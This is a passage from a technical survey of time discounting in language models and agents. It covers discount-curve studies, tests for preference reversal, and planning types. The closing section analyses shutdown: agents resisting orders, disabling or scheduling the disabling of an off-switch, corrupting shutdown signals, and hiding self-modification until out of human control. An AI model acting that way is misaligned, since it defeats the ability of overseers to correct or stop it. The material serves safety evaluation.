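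Their largest experiment tested whether models take deadlines into account when choosing between rewards. Each of 30 models answered 960 prompts offering either $20,000 in six months or between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. Most prompts also stated a deadline. When the deadline was one, two or five years, only the $20,000 could arrive in time. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and the Claude models chose it at least 95% of the time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of the 4B model, chose the larger sum about half the time, because it nearly always picked whichever option was listed first.

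Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the Claude models' success to a crude cut-off at ten years. But a model that reasoned perfectly would have the same cut-off, because that is when the larger sum arrives. Better evidence for their view is that the smaller Claude models became sensitive to the order of the options at deadlines of 20 and 50 years, although Claude Opus 4.7 didn't.

Without a deadline, these prompts are ordinary discounting choices, but the answers don't match the questionnaire results. At k = 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 now and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so Qwen3-4B should take the $20,000. It chose the $100,000 in 97% of cases. People also discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so this may not be peculiar to the model. Still, a k measured with sums below $100 is a poor guide to choices about larger ones.

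The researchers also traced Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507's choices between short-term and long-term options to layers 17 to 35, roughly the upper half of the network, by copying internal activity from one run into another. Adding a fixed vector to the activity at layer 22 multiplied the odds of a long-term completion, relative to a short-term one, by about 3.4. Adding a larger vector degraded the model's writing. This shows that an outsider can shift the model's time preference, but it doesn't reveal a discount function, because the experiment only contrasts short-term with long-term answers and doesn't measure how much weight the model gives each delay.

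A sentence in the prompt can also shift a model's time preference. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices between a sooner payment of up to 20 cents and a later payment of 20 cents, and asked for the first question at which the model would wait. The answers translate into discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95. When the prompt told the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented, the discount factors of DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini moved across most of that range, while GPT-4o's moved in the opposite direction from the instruction. Grok-3 gave the same answer in every trial, and a small Llama model's answers were scattered. One list gives only one point on the discount curve, so the experiment doesn't measure the curve's shape.

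### Which curve fits

*Utility Engineering* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on the shape of models' discount curves. Mazeika and colleagues offered models a choice between $1,000 now and some multiple of it, from half to 30 times, after 1 to 60 months. They estimated the break-even multiple M for each delay, took 1/M as the discount factor, and compared the average errors of the best-fitting exponential and hyperbola. They excluded models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve. The hyperbola fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while the exponential fitted them badly. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse.

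They infer that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but this doesn't follow from the shape of the discount curve alone. For example, a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 per month values a reward 60 months away at less than 2% of what it would be worth now.

Taking 1/M as the discount function also assumes that $2,000 is worth exactly twice as much as $1,000. Value may instead rise with the logarithm of the amount, which is the curve that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, often very closely, to quantities of other goods. Suppose $1,000 has value v, and multiplying a sum by M adds c × ln M to its value. The agent is then indifferent when

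v = D(n) × (v + c × ln M), or ln M = (v/c) × (1/D(n) − 1).

For a hyperbolic discounter, 1/D(n) − 1 is kn, so M grows exponentially and 1/M is an exact exponential curve. An evaluator who ignored how the agent values money would therefore mistake it for an exponential discounter. Correcting for the value of money would also flatten GPT-4o's curve. If its 1/M is a hyperbola and it values money logarithmically, its true discount function flattens out even more than a hyperbola. With or without the correction, if 1/M is an exact hyperbola, the discount function is a mixture of exponentials.

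In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used sums below $100 and delays of up to 180 days. They modelled the chance that a language model would wait for the later reward as a logistic function of the delay between the rewards and the premium, the percentage by which the later reward is larger. For most of the language models, the fitted surface lacked the expected order. Qwen3-4B, for instance, seemed to need less compensation for a longer wait. Qwen3-8B showed the expected order most clearly.

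Their formula can't distinguish exponential from hyperbolic discounting, because it makes the break-even premium a linear function of the delay. When the sooner reward is immediate, that premium is 1/D − 1, which is a straight line for a hyperbola and curves upwards for an exponential. The formula therefore assumes the hyperbolic shape, apart from a possible jump at delay 0. Some of their questions offered the same amounts at 0 and 14 days, at 14 and 28, and at 28 and 42, which could have tested whether impatience declines. But the fit has no term for the delay to the sooner reward, so it gives the same prediction for all three.

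Short delays are also a problem if models are as patient as Kirby's questionnaire suggests. With k = 0.0016 per day, the hyperbolic discount factor is 0.874 after 90 days and 0.776 after 180. An exponential curve that matches it at 180 days gives 0.881 at 90 days, and no evaluator will detect a difference of 0.007 in noisy answers. The curves separate clearly only at delays several times longer than 1/k, which here is 625 days.

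Averaging across runs can create a mixture. If a model acts on a discount factor of 0.9 in half its runs and 0.5 in the other half, every run is exponential, but the average of the curves is a mixture. Taking the median across runs avoids this, because the median of several exponential curves is also exponential. Mazeika and colleagues' break-even points are close to medians, so their result probably doesn't come from averaging.

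Of these studies, only *Utility Engineering* compares hyperbolic with exponential curves, and none tests for a mixture. Its researchers could test for one with their existing data, either by applying the difference test to their estimates at equally spaced delays or by fitting a mixture of two exponentials alongside the hyperbola. None of the studies retests a model on the same rewards after time has passed.

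### Declining impatience is not a reversal

In a well-known example, the psychiatrist George Ainslie reported that most adults would rather have $50 now than $100 in two years, but almost nobody prefers $50 in four years to $100 in six. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses questions like these and counts a model as a hyperbolic discounter if it takes the smaller reward when that reward is immediate but the larger one when both are distant. The paper links hyperbolic discounting to inconsistent preferences over time.

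The pair of answers shows less than that. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) points out that an agent whose discounting changes at random can also give Ainslie's answers, so the answers don't identify a particular discount curve. More importantly, both answers come from the same day, so they don't show a preference changing over time.

Ainslie's answers violate stationarity, because moving both rewards later changes today's ranking, but they don't show a violation of time invariance or time consistency. Violating stationarity isn't a fault in itself, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that stationarity has no intuitive appeal, since someone can violate it and never disagree with their later self. An evaluator can infer a reversal from non-stationary answers only by assuming time invariance, meaning that the agent would answer the same questions in the same way on a later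 date.

Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested that assumption on 117 economics students. Each made choices between $100 and an amount from $99 to $110 a week later, once with the $100 paid immediately and once with it paid in four weeks. Four weeks later they chose again, this time with the $100 paid immediately.

If Halevy had stopped after the first day, he would have misjudged 40 of the 117. For 15 students, impatience depended on the delay but the later choices matched the earlier ones. Another 25 looked perfectly stationary on the first day and then changed their minds. Only three showed the textbook pattern, in which people are more impatient about immediate rewards, stay that way, and so reverse. (These counts treat any difference in the switching amount as real. Allowing for a difference of one line on the list raises the share of consistent students from 48% to almost 60%.)

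If a language model has no memory of earlier conversations and no access to the date, a choice between $100 now and $110 in a week is the same prompt today as it will be in a month, so its preferences are time-invariant by construction. Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third, so declining impatience measured on a single day is enough to show that the model's later choices will depart from its earlier plans. This inference fails for agents that keep notes, have access to a clock or carry on a long conversation. These are also the agents most likely to make plans.

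### A test on two dates

Halevy's design needs three numbers, which can be the smallest acceptable later rewards:

- A is what the agent must get after a further delay d to give up 100 now.
- B is what it must get at T + d to give up 100 at T, when the evaluator asks today.
- C is what it must get at T + d to give up 100 at T, when the evaluator waits until T to ask.

For an AI agent, the procedure could go as follows.

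1. Choose delays long enough to matter. With k = 0.0016 per day and Halevy's dates, A would be 101.12 and B would be 101.07, a gap of five cents. With T and d both at 625 days, they would be 200 and 150, but nobody wants to wait that long. It is more practical to use rewards inside a task and to measure delay in steps or hours.
2. Ask for A and B in separate copies of the same conversation, so that one answer can't influence the other. Use several wordings and both option orders.
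3. Ask for B again at once in fresh copies. Any difference from the first answers is noise.
4. Let the delay pass while the agent does real work. A sentence saying that four weeks have gone by tests only how the model responds to that sentence.
5. Make three versions of the agent's memory: one complete, one with the work but not the earlier answers, and one empty. Ask each version for C.
6. Deliver the rewards.

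Step 3 matters because a model's preferred action often changes even without any delay. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents' written reasoning at many points and checked which action they preferred. Over 1,276 decisions, the preferred action changed six times on average before it settled. A study that runs each model once, as *CogBench* (2024) does with its 10 to 13 discounting questions, cannot distinguish these changes from a preference reversal.

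The table gives the possible results and the number of Halevy's students in each class. "Equal" means equal within the noise from step 3.

| Result | Property that holds | Students | What it suggests about an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C are equal | All three | 41 | It discounts exponentially over these delays and doesn't reverse |
| A and C are equal, B differs | Time invariance only | 12 | If it has a mixture, the weights are fixed. With B below A, it plans to wait and later takes the sooner reward |
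| B and C are equal, A differs | Time consistency only | 15 | It updates its weights or is repeating a remembered answer. It doesn't reverse |
| A and B are equal, C differs | Stationarity only | 25 | Its patience changed during the delay, which a test on one day would miss |
| All three differ | None | 24 | If C lies between B and A, it may be updating too little. Otherwise, its preferences have drifted |

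If B is above A and C equals A, the agent is more impatient about distant rewards than about near ones. It plans to take the sooner reward but then waits for the later one, and its discount curve can't be a mixture of exponentials.

The three versions of memory help to explain a result in which B and C are equal. Halevy notes that a student who remembered the earlier answers and stuck to them would count as consistent, even if their preferences had changed. He made this harder by withholding the old list, but he couldn't erase the students' memories, whereas an evaluator can erase an agent's. If the agent keeps to its plan with a complete memory but reverses once the earlier answers are removed, the record of the plan was keeping it consistent. If it stays consistent without those answers but not with an empty memory, its experience during the delay explains the consistency, as one would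 expect from an agent that updates its weights on having survived. With an empty memory, C should equal A, so this version is also a check on the wording.

A few dozen runs are too few to detect small effects. If the agent waits in 80 of 100 runs when asked early and in 50 of 100 when asked late, the gap is more than four standard errors. That calculation assumes the runs are independent. If a model answers a prompt almost the same way every time, a hundred repeats of that prompt amount to little more than one observation.

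### Other explanations for the answers

A language model is trained on many accounts of how people answer these questions, so it may be reproducing them. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues told the Qwen models to answer as heroin patients, the questionnaire k rose by a factor of about 1.6, not far from the doubling Kirby found in real patients. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) reports that GPT's answers were more patient in languages that mark the future only weakly, and economists have made a similar claim about human speakers. Imitation may still predict what a model will do when it plays the same role at work. But we can't learn how a model will behave as a coding agent from a questionnaire it recognises, so an evaluator should embed the choice in an unfamiliar task where the agent has to act on it.

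Doubt about payment is harder to remove. Halevy's earlier example of the worthless promise showed that an agent with no impatience can answer like a quasi-hyperbolic discounter if it thinks the promised rewards may never come. A chat model has good grounds for such doubt, because the conversation will probably be over before next month. In his 2015 experiment, Halevy started some students a week later than the others, so that they saw members of the first group being paid. An evaluator can likewise start with a few small rewards that arrive on time. Another common remedy is to delay both rewards slightly, so that neither is certain. But this also removes the immediate reward, and a quasi-hyperbolic agent reverses only when one of the rewards is immediate.

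The order of the options can make a model appear to have a time preference that it doesn't have. In the deadline experiment's prompts without a deadline, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the later reward every time when it was listed second and 23% of the time when it was listed first. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 94% and 17%. The models' averages across the two orders, 62% and 55%, mostly reflect a tendency to pick the second option rather than mild patience. Randomising the order hides this bias without removing it, so evaluators should report results for each order separately and be wary of any question where they differ.

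Money may also have no value to a model that can't spend it. About a third of Halevy's students whose patience changed over time had chosen the immediate payment on every line of a list, and he suspects that some were short of cash. Qwen3-4B gave similar reasons for taking money at once, though it has no expenses. A well-informed model might instead calculate with market interest rates, which would produce an exponential curve regardless of the model's own preferences.

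It is better to use a reward that the agent already pursues in its work. For example, a coding agent could choose between submitting a partial fix now for some credit and working another 50 steps on a complete fix for more credit. Before measuring the effect of delay, the evaluator should check that the agent reliably takes the larger of two rewards that arrive at the same time. If the agent fails this check, a fitted k has no clear meaning. *LLM economicus?* similarly tested whether each model preferred some money to none and valued a sum less the later it came.

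## Predicting how an agent acts when its preferences reverse

An agent whose mixture has fixed weights will reverse its preferences when its task offers rewards inside the reversal window. What it does then depends on how it plans. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define resolute, naive and sophisticated policies more exactly:

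- A resolute agent always maximises discounted reward as measured from its first step.
- A naive agent works out the best plan from where it is now, takes the first action of that plan, and starts again at the next step.
- A sophisticated agent takes the best action now, given what it will actually do later.

### Joining a gym

In their main example, an agent can go home for a reward of 0 or buy a gym membership for a reward of −1. If it buys the membership, it can then exercise for a reward of −16 or go home for 0. One step after exercising, it gets the benefits, a reward of 30. The agent multiplies the value of a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t).

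| Plan | Value before joining | Value once at the gym |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | |
| Join, then go home | −1 | 0 |
| Join, exercise and enjoy the benefits | −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 | −16 + 30/2 = −1 |

The resolute agent joins and exercises. The naive agent joins because it plans to exercise, then changes its mind and goes home, which is the worst of the three outcomes by its original preferences. The sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins.

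An agent that updates its weights also joins and exercises, but it doesn't have to overrule its current preferences. After one step, its k falls from 1 to 1/2, so the 30 is worth 20 and exercising is worth 4. Skalse and Abate prove that with exponential discounting, the three kinds of policy are all the same as the ordinary optimal one.

They also prove that all three exist in any task that must end within a fixed number of steps, and that none needs to involve chance. Naive and sophisticated agents can use a stationary policy, which depends only on the present situation. A resolute agent may also need to know how long it has been running. For example, suppose a resolute agent can have 2 now or 3 one step later. If this is its first step, the values are 2 and 1.5, so it takes the 2. If it reaches the same choice two steps into its run, the values by its original weights are 2/3 and 3/4, so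 it waits for the 3, but a stationary policy would have to treat both cases the same way.

### Planning as a game between successive selves

A sophisticated agent has to predict its own later choices. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game with one player for each step. Each player chooses only that step's action, and judges the whole sequence of rewards by that step's discount weights. A solution is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a policy that no player could improve on by changing only its own action, whatever happened before.

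If the game has a last step, backward induction finds a solution. The last player faces an ordinary choice. The player before that takes the last player's choice as given, and so on back to the start.

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the first player can take 4 and get nothing more, or take 1 and leave the next choice to the second player. The second player can take 3, or take 1 and get another 3 at the third step. The first player's weights on the three steps are 2, 1 and 2, so it values the sequence 1, 1, 3 at 9 and taking the 4 at 8. But the second player's weights on the last two steps are 3 and 1, so it values the immediate 3 at 9 and the other option at 6. The second player would take the 3, leaving the first with a total of 5, so the first player should take the 4. A naive agent would take the 1 because it expects a total of 9, but it would get 5.

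There can be more than one solution, because a later player may be indifferent between options that an earlier player values differently. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent can take 1/2 now or go on to a second choice, between 1 immediately and 2 a step later. At the second choice, both options are worth 1, but from the first step they are worth 1/2 and 2/3. If the agent will wait for the 2, it should go on. If it will take the 1, going on is worth no more than taking the 1/2 now. Both policies are sophisticated, but they have different values. Exponential discounting avoids this because an agent that is indifferent later would also have been indifferent earlier.

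Mixing these two policies can produce one that isn't sophisticated. Suppose the agent tosses a separate coin at each choice to decide which policy to follow. Going on is then worth 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3, so the agent should always go on, but half the time it takes the 1/2. Tossing one coin at the start and following the chosen policy throughout avoids this problem. Averaging the action probabilities of two trained agents is like tossing a separate coin at each choice, so the combined agent may plan worse than either original.

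When a task has no fixed end, a stationary sophisticated policy may have to choose at random. In another of their examples, an agent can either set off for a reward of 100 that arrives after 29 steps or take a reward of 1, with a 99% chance each time of facing the same choice again two steps later. Setting off is worth 3.33 and taking the 1 at every opportunity is worth 3.01, so the agent should set off. But if it will set off at the next opportunity anyway, it should take the 1 first, for a total of about 4.1. The stationary solution is to set off with a probability of about 1.3% each time.

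In this example, only stationary sophisticated policies must involve chance, although Skalse and Abate say that all sophisticated policies must. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent that remembers its history has an equilibrium without chance whenever the value still to come shrinks to zero over time. Here, the agent could plan to set off at every 34th opportunity and take the 1 at all the others.

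Strotz's advice was to find the plans that the agent would actually follow and then choose the best of them. Huang and Zhou (2018), in *Optimal Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Stopping Problems in Continuous Time*, point out that later work had concentrated on finding the plans. Choosing among them is difficult because the players may disagree about which equilibrium is best. Huang and Zhou study an agent that watches a randomly changing quantity and decides when to stop and collect a reward that depends on it. If D(s) × D(t) is never more than D(s + t), and some technical conditions hold, one equilibrium is at least as good as every other from every starting point. Every mixture of exponentials satisfies this inequality, because the discounters that give more weight to rewards at delay s also give more weight to rewards at delay t.

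### When foresight helps and when it hurts

Foresight doesn't always lead to a better result. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (Hu and Zhou, 2024) studies two kinds of task for a quasi-hyperbolic agent with δ = 1. In one, the agent takes a loss immediately and is rewarded later. In the other, it can collect a growing reward at any time.

For the first kind, suppose β is 0.5 and the agent, now at step 0, must do a job by step 4. Doing the job gives an immediate reward of −3 and a later reward of 20, which falls by 2 for every step of delay. Doing it now is worth 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7, while doing it at the next step is worth 0.5 × (18 − 3) = 7.5. The naive agent therefore puts the job off, and does so again at every step until the deadline. The sophisticated agent knows that if it doesn't act now, it will wait until step 2, which is worth only 6.5, so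 it does the job at once.

For the second kind, suppose β is 0.7 and the reward grows from 41 at step 0 to 51, 64, 80 and finally 100 at step 4. At step 3, any agent without a commitment will take the 80, because the 100 is worth only 70 to it. The sophisticated agent foresees this at step 2, where the 80 is worth 56, so it would take the 64. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the sophisticated agent takes the 41 immediately. The naive agent waits until step 3 because it wrongly expects to hold out for the 100, then takes the 80.

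| Value judged at the start | Resolute | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job with an immediate cost | 7.5 (step 1) | 4.5 (step 4) | 7 (step 0) |
| Growing reward | 70 (step 4) | 56 (step 3) | 41 (step 0) |

*Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) represents a task as a graph in which an agent has to reach a goal. When choosing, the agent multiplies the cost of its next step by a bias b. If the task involves only costs, a sophisticated agent's total cost is at most b times the lowest possible.

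The proof works backwards from the goal. Suppose that from every position the agent could reach next, its true cost is at most b times the lowest possible. The true cost of its chosen route is no more than its biased estimate, which is the true cost of what follows the next step plus b times the cost of that step. The agent chooses the step with the lowest estimate, so this estimate is no more than the one for the first step of the lowest-cost route. What follows that first step costs at most b times the lowest possible amount, so its estimate, and therefore the agent's true cost, is at most b times the lowest total.

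Naive agents can also become sophisticated by observing themselves. In Hu and Zhou's procedure, the agent goes through the task, sees what it actually did at each step, and then plans again on the assumption that its later choices will be the same as last time. If the last step is T, it needs at most T − 1 rounds. (*General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency* (2026) uses a similar procedure in continuous time.)

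The change isn't always gradual. In the job example, the agent first acts at step 4, then at step 0 in the next round, then step 2, and finally step 0 again. An AI agent that keeps notes from earlier runs might therefore change its behaviour several times before settling, even though its preferences stay the same.

### Agents that keep postponing

The agent described earlier that looks only two steps ahead is an extreme case of naive planning. At each step it plans to collect a growing reward at the next step, so it never collects anything. A sophisticated version would collect. The present player should wait if the next player will collect, but otherwise should collect now, because any later reward is beyond the two-step horizon. This gives two equilibria, one in which the agent collects at odd-numbered steps and one at even-numbered steps. The agent gets 1/2 at the first step in the odd-numbered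 equilibrium or 2/3 at the second step in the even-numbered equilibrium, and Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first player should choose the even-numbered equilibrium.

Unlike the two-step horizon, a mixture of exponentials wouldn't make a naive agent wait forever in this way. As the planned date approaches, the planned reward gains value relative to any later one, so the agent collects on that date or earlier. But a mixture can still cause endless postponement if starting a task means incurring a penalty or giving up a small immediate reward.

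Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, report a simulated example of this. At each step, their agent could take a reward of 4 or move towards a reward of 1,000, which took six moves to reach. Taking the 4 sent it back to the start. With a hyperbolic discount function and k = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then go for the 1,000, so it never went for the 1,000. It earned 792 over 200 steps, while an agent that always headed for the 1,000 would have earned 33,000.

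However, the paper's formula and parameters predict that the agent would set off immediately. Doing so is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, while taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 6), or about 88.7.

By the same calculation, postponement should begin only when k is about 8, but the experiments covered values from 1 to 3. Lamont and colleagues also report that the agent was short-sighted at lower values of k and far-sighted at higher ones, which is the opposite of what this formula implies. The problem could be in the code or in the planning program, which samples possible futures instead of checking them all. The simulation illustrates procrastination well, but we can't use it to determine how steep a discount function has to be to cause procrastination.

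### Which training methods favour which policy

How a training method assigns credit for rewards should affect which kind of policy it produces. Most of what follows is inference from how the methods work, because none of these papers trains the same agent in all three ways and compares the results.

The first approach scores the whole episode, measuring every delay from the start of the episode. In the gym example, joining and exercising scores 1, staying at home scores 0, and joining and then going home scores −1. Training therefore favours the resolute policy.

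In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) deliberately use this objective. They say that Fedus and colleagues, whose agent averages over several discount factors, overlooked the need for a policy that depends on time. Their version allows for this, and they report that it did better on Atari games. Consistency may not have caused the improvement, because a hyperbolic agent that measures delays from the start also becomes more patient during the episode, which could raise its score by itself.

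An agent that can't tell how many steps have passed may not be able to learn the resolute policy. In the earlier choice between 2 now and 3 a step later, suppose half the episodes begin at the choice and half begin two steps before it. Always taking the 2 scores an average of 1.33, and always waiting scores 1.125. Training would therefore favour always taking the 2, although a resolute agent would wait in the episodes that begin two steps before the choice.

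A second approach restarts the discounting at each action and credits the action with the rewards that actually followed it. This should favour the sophisticated policy. At the gym, the agent learns that exercising is worth −1, so it learns to go home. Once it reliably does so, joining brings only −1, and it learns not to join.

Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, designed an algorithm that aims for this result directly. It works backwards from the last step and improves each choice while holding the later ones fixed. They think an agent that acts for a person may be better off with such a policy than with the plan that looks best at the start, because it should be free to reconsider as circumstances change. Changing circumstances are a good reason to let the agent respond to new information, but a resolute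 policy can also do this, since it can specify a different action for each thing the agent might observe.

A program is likely to behave naively if it makes a new plan at every step and assumes that it will follow that plan to the end, as in Lamont and colleagues' simulation. Fedus and colleagues' agent should also be naive if its heads learn separately. Suppose it has a head for every discount factor from 0 to 1, with equal weights. Heads with factors above 8/15 value joining the gym as if the agent will then exercise, and the others value it as if the agent will go home. The average value of joining is about 1.76, so the agent joins. At the gym, the average value of exercising is −1, so it goes home. Training every head on the action that the whole agent would choose, as suggested in the earlier section, would make the agent sophisticated.

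Knowing that a language model was trained on a single undiscounted reward for each answer does little to help predict how it will handle preference reversals, because that training creates none. A model that has learned hyperbolic choices from human writing could have learned any of the three ways of handling reversals.

### Telling the three apart

The evaluator can also use the gym example as a test by adding a second kind of membership that doesn't let the agent go home without exercising. The table includes an impatient exponential agent for comparison.

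| Agent | Ordinary membership | If placed at the gym after one step | Membership that requires exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Joins | Exercises | Joins |
| Naive | Joins | Goes home | Joins |
| Sophisticated | Declines | Goes home | Joins |
| Exponential, γ = 0.5 | Declines | Goes home | Declines |

The third test is needed because an agent that declines the ordinary membership might be too impatient to want the benefits. A sophisticated agent wants them but doesn't expect to exercise unless it has to, so it declines the ordinary membership but accepts one that removes the option to go home. (Agents that remove their own options in this way belong under the topic of promises and long plans.) In the second test, the agent must know that it has already been active for one step. Otherwise, a resolute agent will treat the gym as its starting point and go home.

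The resolute agent and one that updates its weights make the same choices throughout, because both value the remaining dates as they did at the start. In practice, an agent may be resolute only about its original plan. The evaluator can check this by offering it a choice between two dated rewards that the plan didn't cover. If it chooses as impatiently as it would have at the start, its weights are fixed and it is only keeping to its plan.

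In some tasks, naive and sophisticated agents act the same way. *Being serious about non-commitment* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2006) proves this for a standard saving problem in which the benefit of spending rises with the logarithm of the amount spent.

Naive and sophisticated agents can act identically, even though only the sophisticated agent foresees its preference reversal. Suppose a quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has one cake to eat over three steps, and values each portion at the logarithm of its size. The naive agent eats half at the first step and plans to eat a quarter at each of the others. At the second step, it eats a third of the original cake instead, leaving a sixth. The sophisticated agent foresees that it will divide whatever is left in the same proportions, but it still eats half at the first step. With logarithmic values, the loss from that later division is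 the same however much it saves, so foreseeing the loss doesn't change how much it saves. Only a resolute agent would act differently, by keeping to the original plan and eating a quarter at each of the last two steps.

Asking the agent at the start what it will do later can help in such cases, since a naive agent should predict its behaviour wrongly and a sophisticated one correctly. A language model's answer is weaker evidence, because the model may draw on general knowledge about procrastination that it doesn't use when it acts. Evaluators should also run the tests on fresh copies of the agent, because an agent that remembers its earlier failures may become sophisticated.

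### Why behaviour can mislead about goals

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It requires an assumption about how the agent turns goals into actions, and a wrong assumption can produce a wrong answer even if the data are perfect. For example, the naive and sophisticated agents have the same goals and the same discount function, but the naive agent pays for a membership and leaves, while the sophisticated agent stays at home. Someone who assumes that agents never change their minds might conclude that the naive agent likes having memberships and that the sophisticated agent doesn't care about the benefits of exercise.

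Skalse and Abate show that knowing the discount function and the kind of policy isn't always enough either. They consider agents that choose actions with higher values more often, but not always, so an observer can learn more from their behaviour than which action is best. The next table gives two sets of rewards for the gym that produce exactly the same behaviour in an agent with the discount function 1/(1 + t).

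| Action | Original reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go home without joining | 0 | 0 |
| Join | −1 | 19 |
| Go home from the gym | 0 | −40 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

The alternative adds 20 for joining and subtracts 40 from whatever the agent does next. The agent halves the value of a reward one step away, so these changes cancel out when it decides whether to join. At the gym, both options are worse by 40, so the choice between them doesn't change. This is true for naive, sophisticated and resolute agents.

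The difference matters if someone uses the inferred goals with another discount function. Suppose a designer wants an assistant to pursue a person's goals more patiently than the person does, with an exponential discount factor of 0.9. Joining and exercising is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9 under the original rewards, so the assistant should recommend it. It is worth 19 − 50.4 + 24.3 = −7.1 under the alternative rewards, so the assistant should recommend staying at home. The designer cannot tell which recommendation is right from the person's behaviour in this task, however much data there is.

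Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in almost any task with a limited number of steps, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes next and the two discount functions differ at delay 1. If the functions first differ at a longer delay, the problem still arises in at least one task. Their theorems assume that the observer sees behaviour in only one task and knows nothing about the rewards in advance. Observing the agent in several tasks, or knowing some of the rewards, could rule out many of the alternatives. In the gym example, it would be enough to know that going home is worth 0 wherever the agent starts.

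## Judging the effect on shutdown

Whether a preference reversal makes an agent resist shutdown or accept it depends on whether resisting brings its gain first or its loss first.

### One discount curve, two opposite reversals

Suppose an agent discounts by 1/(1 + t), where t is in days and the weights are fixed. It knows on Monday that an order to shut down will come on Tuesday, and it values complying at 0.

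In the first case, resisting brings the agent a reward of 16 at once and a loss of 30 a day later. For example, the agent could ignore the order and submit a nearly finished job, but its operators would then give a better job to another system. On Monday, resisting is worth 16/2 − 30/3 = −2, so the agent plans to comply. On Tuesday, it is worth 16 − 30/2 = 1, so the agent resists.

In the second case, an agent that resists loses 16 at once, because it has to stop working to disable its off-switch, and gains 30 a day later, because it is still running and gets more done. On Monday, the agent values resisting at 2 and plans to resist, but on Tuesday it values resisting at −1 and complies.

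| Resisting | Value on Monday | Value on Tuesday, fixed weights | Value on Tuesday, updated weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 16, then costs 30 | −2, plans to comply | 1, resists | −4, complies |
| Costs 16, then pays 30 | 2, plans to resist | −1, complies | 4, resists |

An evaluator who asked this agent only about its plans would wrongly trust it in the first case and wrongly distrust it in the second.

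With a day's notice, the reversal happens only if the later amount is between 24 and 32. Above 32, the later loss in the first case makes the agent comply on both days, and the later gain in the second makes it resist on both days. With ten days' notice, the range widens to between about 17.5 and 32, because the longer notice changes the agent's plan but not its choice on Tuesday. Longer notice can therefore make an agent's intentions look better without improving its behaviour.

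A designer can prevent the first reversal by changing when the rewards arrive. If the credit for the finished job also comes a day later, resisting is worth (16 − 30)/2 = −7 on Tuesday, and the agent complies.

Suppose that in the second case no date is set for the order, and the agent can disable the switch on any day. Disabling it today is worth −1, tomorrow 2, and the day after about 2.2, and the value falls after that. A naive agent always plans to disable the switch in two days, so it never does. This is the same kind of procrastination as in Lamont and colleagues' simulation, but here it keeps the off-switch working.

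Relying on this would be unwise. If disabling the switch cost less than 10, the agent would do it at once. At a cost of 12, it would keep postponing if no shutdown date was set, but if it knew the date, it would act on the last day before, because acting then is worth 3 and never acting is worth nothing. Announcing the date could therefore lead an agent that had been procrastinating to disable the switch.

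### What foresight and consistency change

A sophisticated agent knows on Monday what it will do on Tuesday. In the first case, it would give up anything worth less than 2 to make sure it complies, perhaps by handing back the password it needs to carry on. In the second case, it would give up just as much to make sure it resists, perhaps by starting a program on Monday that will disable the switch on Tuesday. If it has no way to bind itself, it resists in the first case and complies in the second, as a naive agent would. An agent that removes its own later options may make itself safer or more dangerous, so an evaluator has to look at which options it removes.

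Miller and Yampolskiy suggest some less obvious ways for an agent to bind its later self. It might reduce that self's intelligence and resources, or corrupt the information that reaches it. Corrupting the information could mean stopping the shutdown order from reaching the part of the system that would obey it.

With updated weights, the agent does what it planned in both cases. Surviving Monday lowers its k to 1/2, which doubles the values of −2 and 2. A resolute agent also carries out both plans, though it has to act against its current preferences to do so.

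Miller and Yampolskiy urge programmers to give agents time-consistent preferences when they can, "to somewhat simplify the alignment problem". Consistency makes an agent more predictable, because an evaluator who learns its plan on Monday knows what it will do on Tuesday. But in the second case, the inconsistent agent shuts down and the consistent one resists. Making an agent consistent without first checking its plans could therefore turn one that would shut down into one that resists.

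The agent might also make that repair itself. If it rewrites its discount function on Monday in the way they describe, it will resist shutdown on Tuesday. They add that an agent might delay the rewrite until it is out of human control, to hide its ability to change itself. Until then, tests would show an inconsistent agent that gives in whenever it is ordered to shut down.

### Why patient agents care about the button

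Both cases take the costs and benefits as given. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves three theorems about why a useful agent would care whether it is shut down.

The first concerns a moment when the agent can affect only the chance that somebody presses its shutdown button. The agent will try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will try to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and has no objection to manipulating the button in itself.

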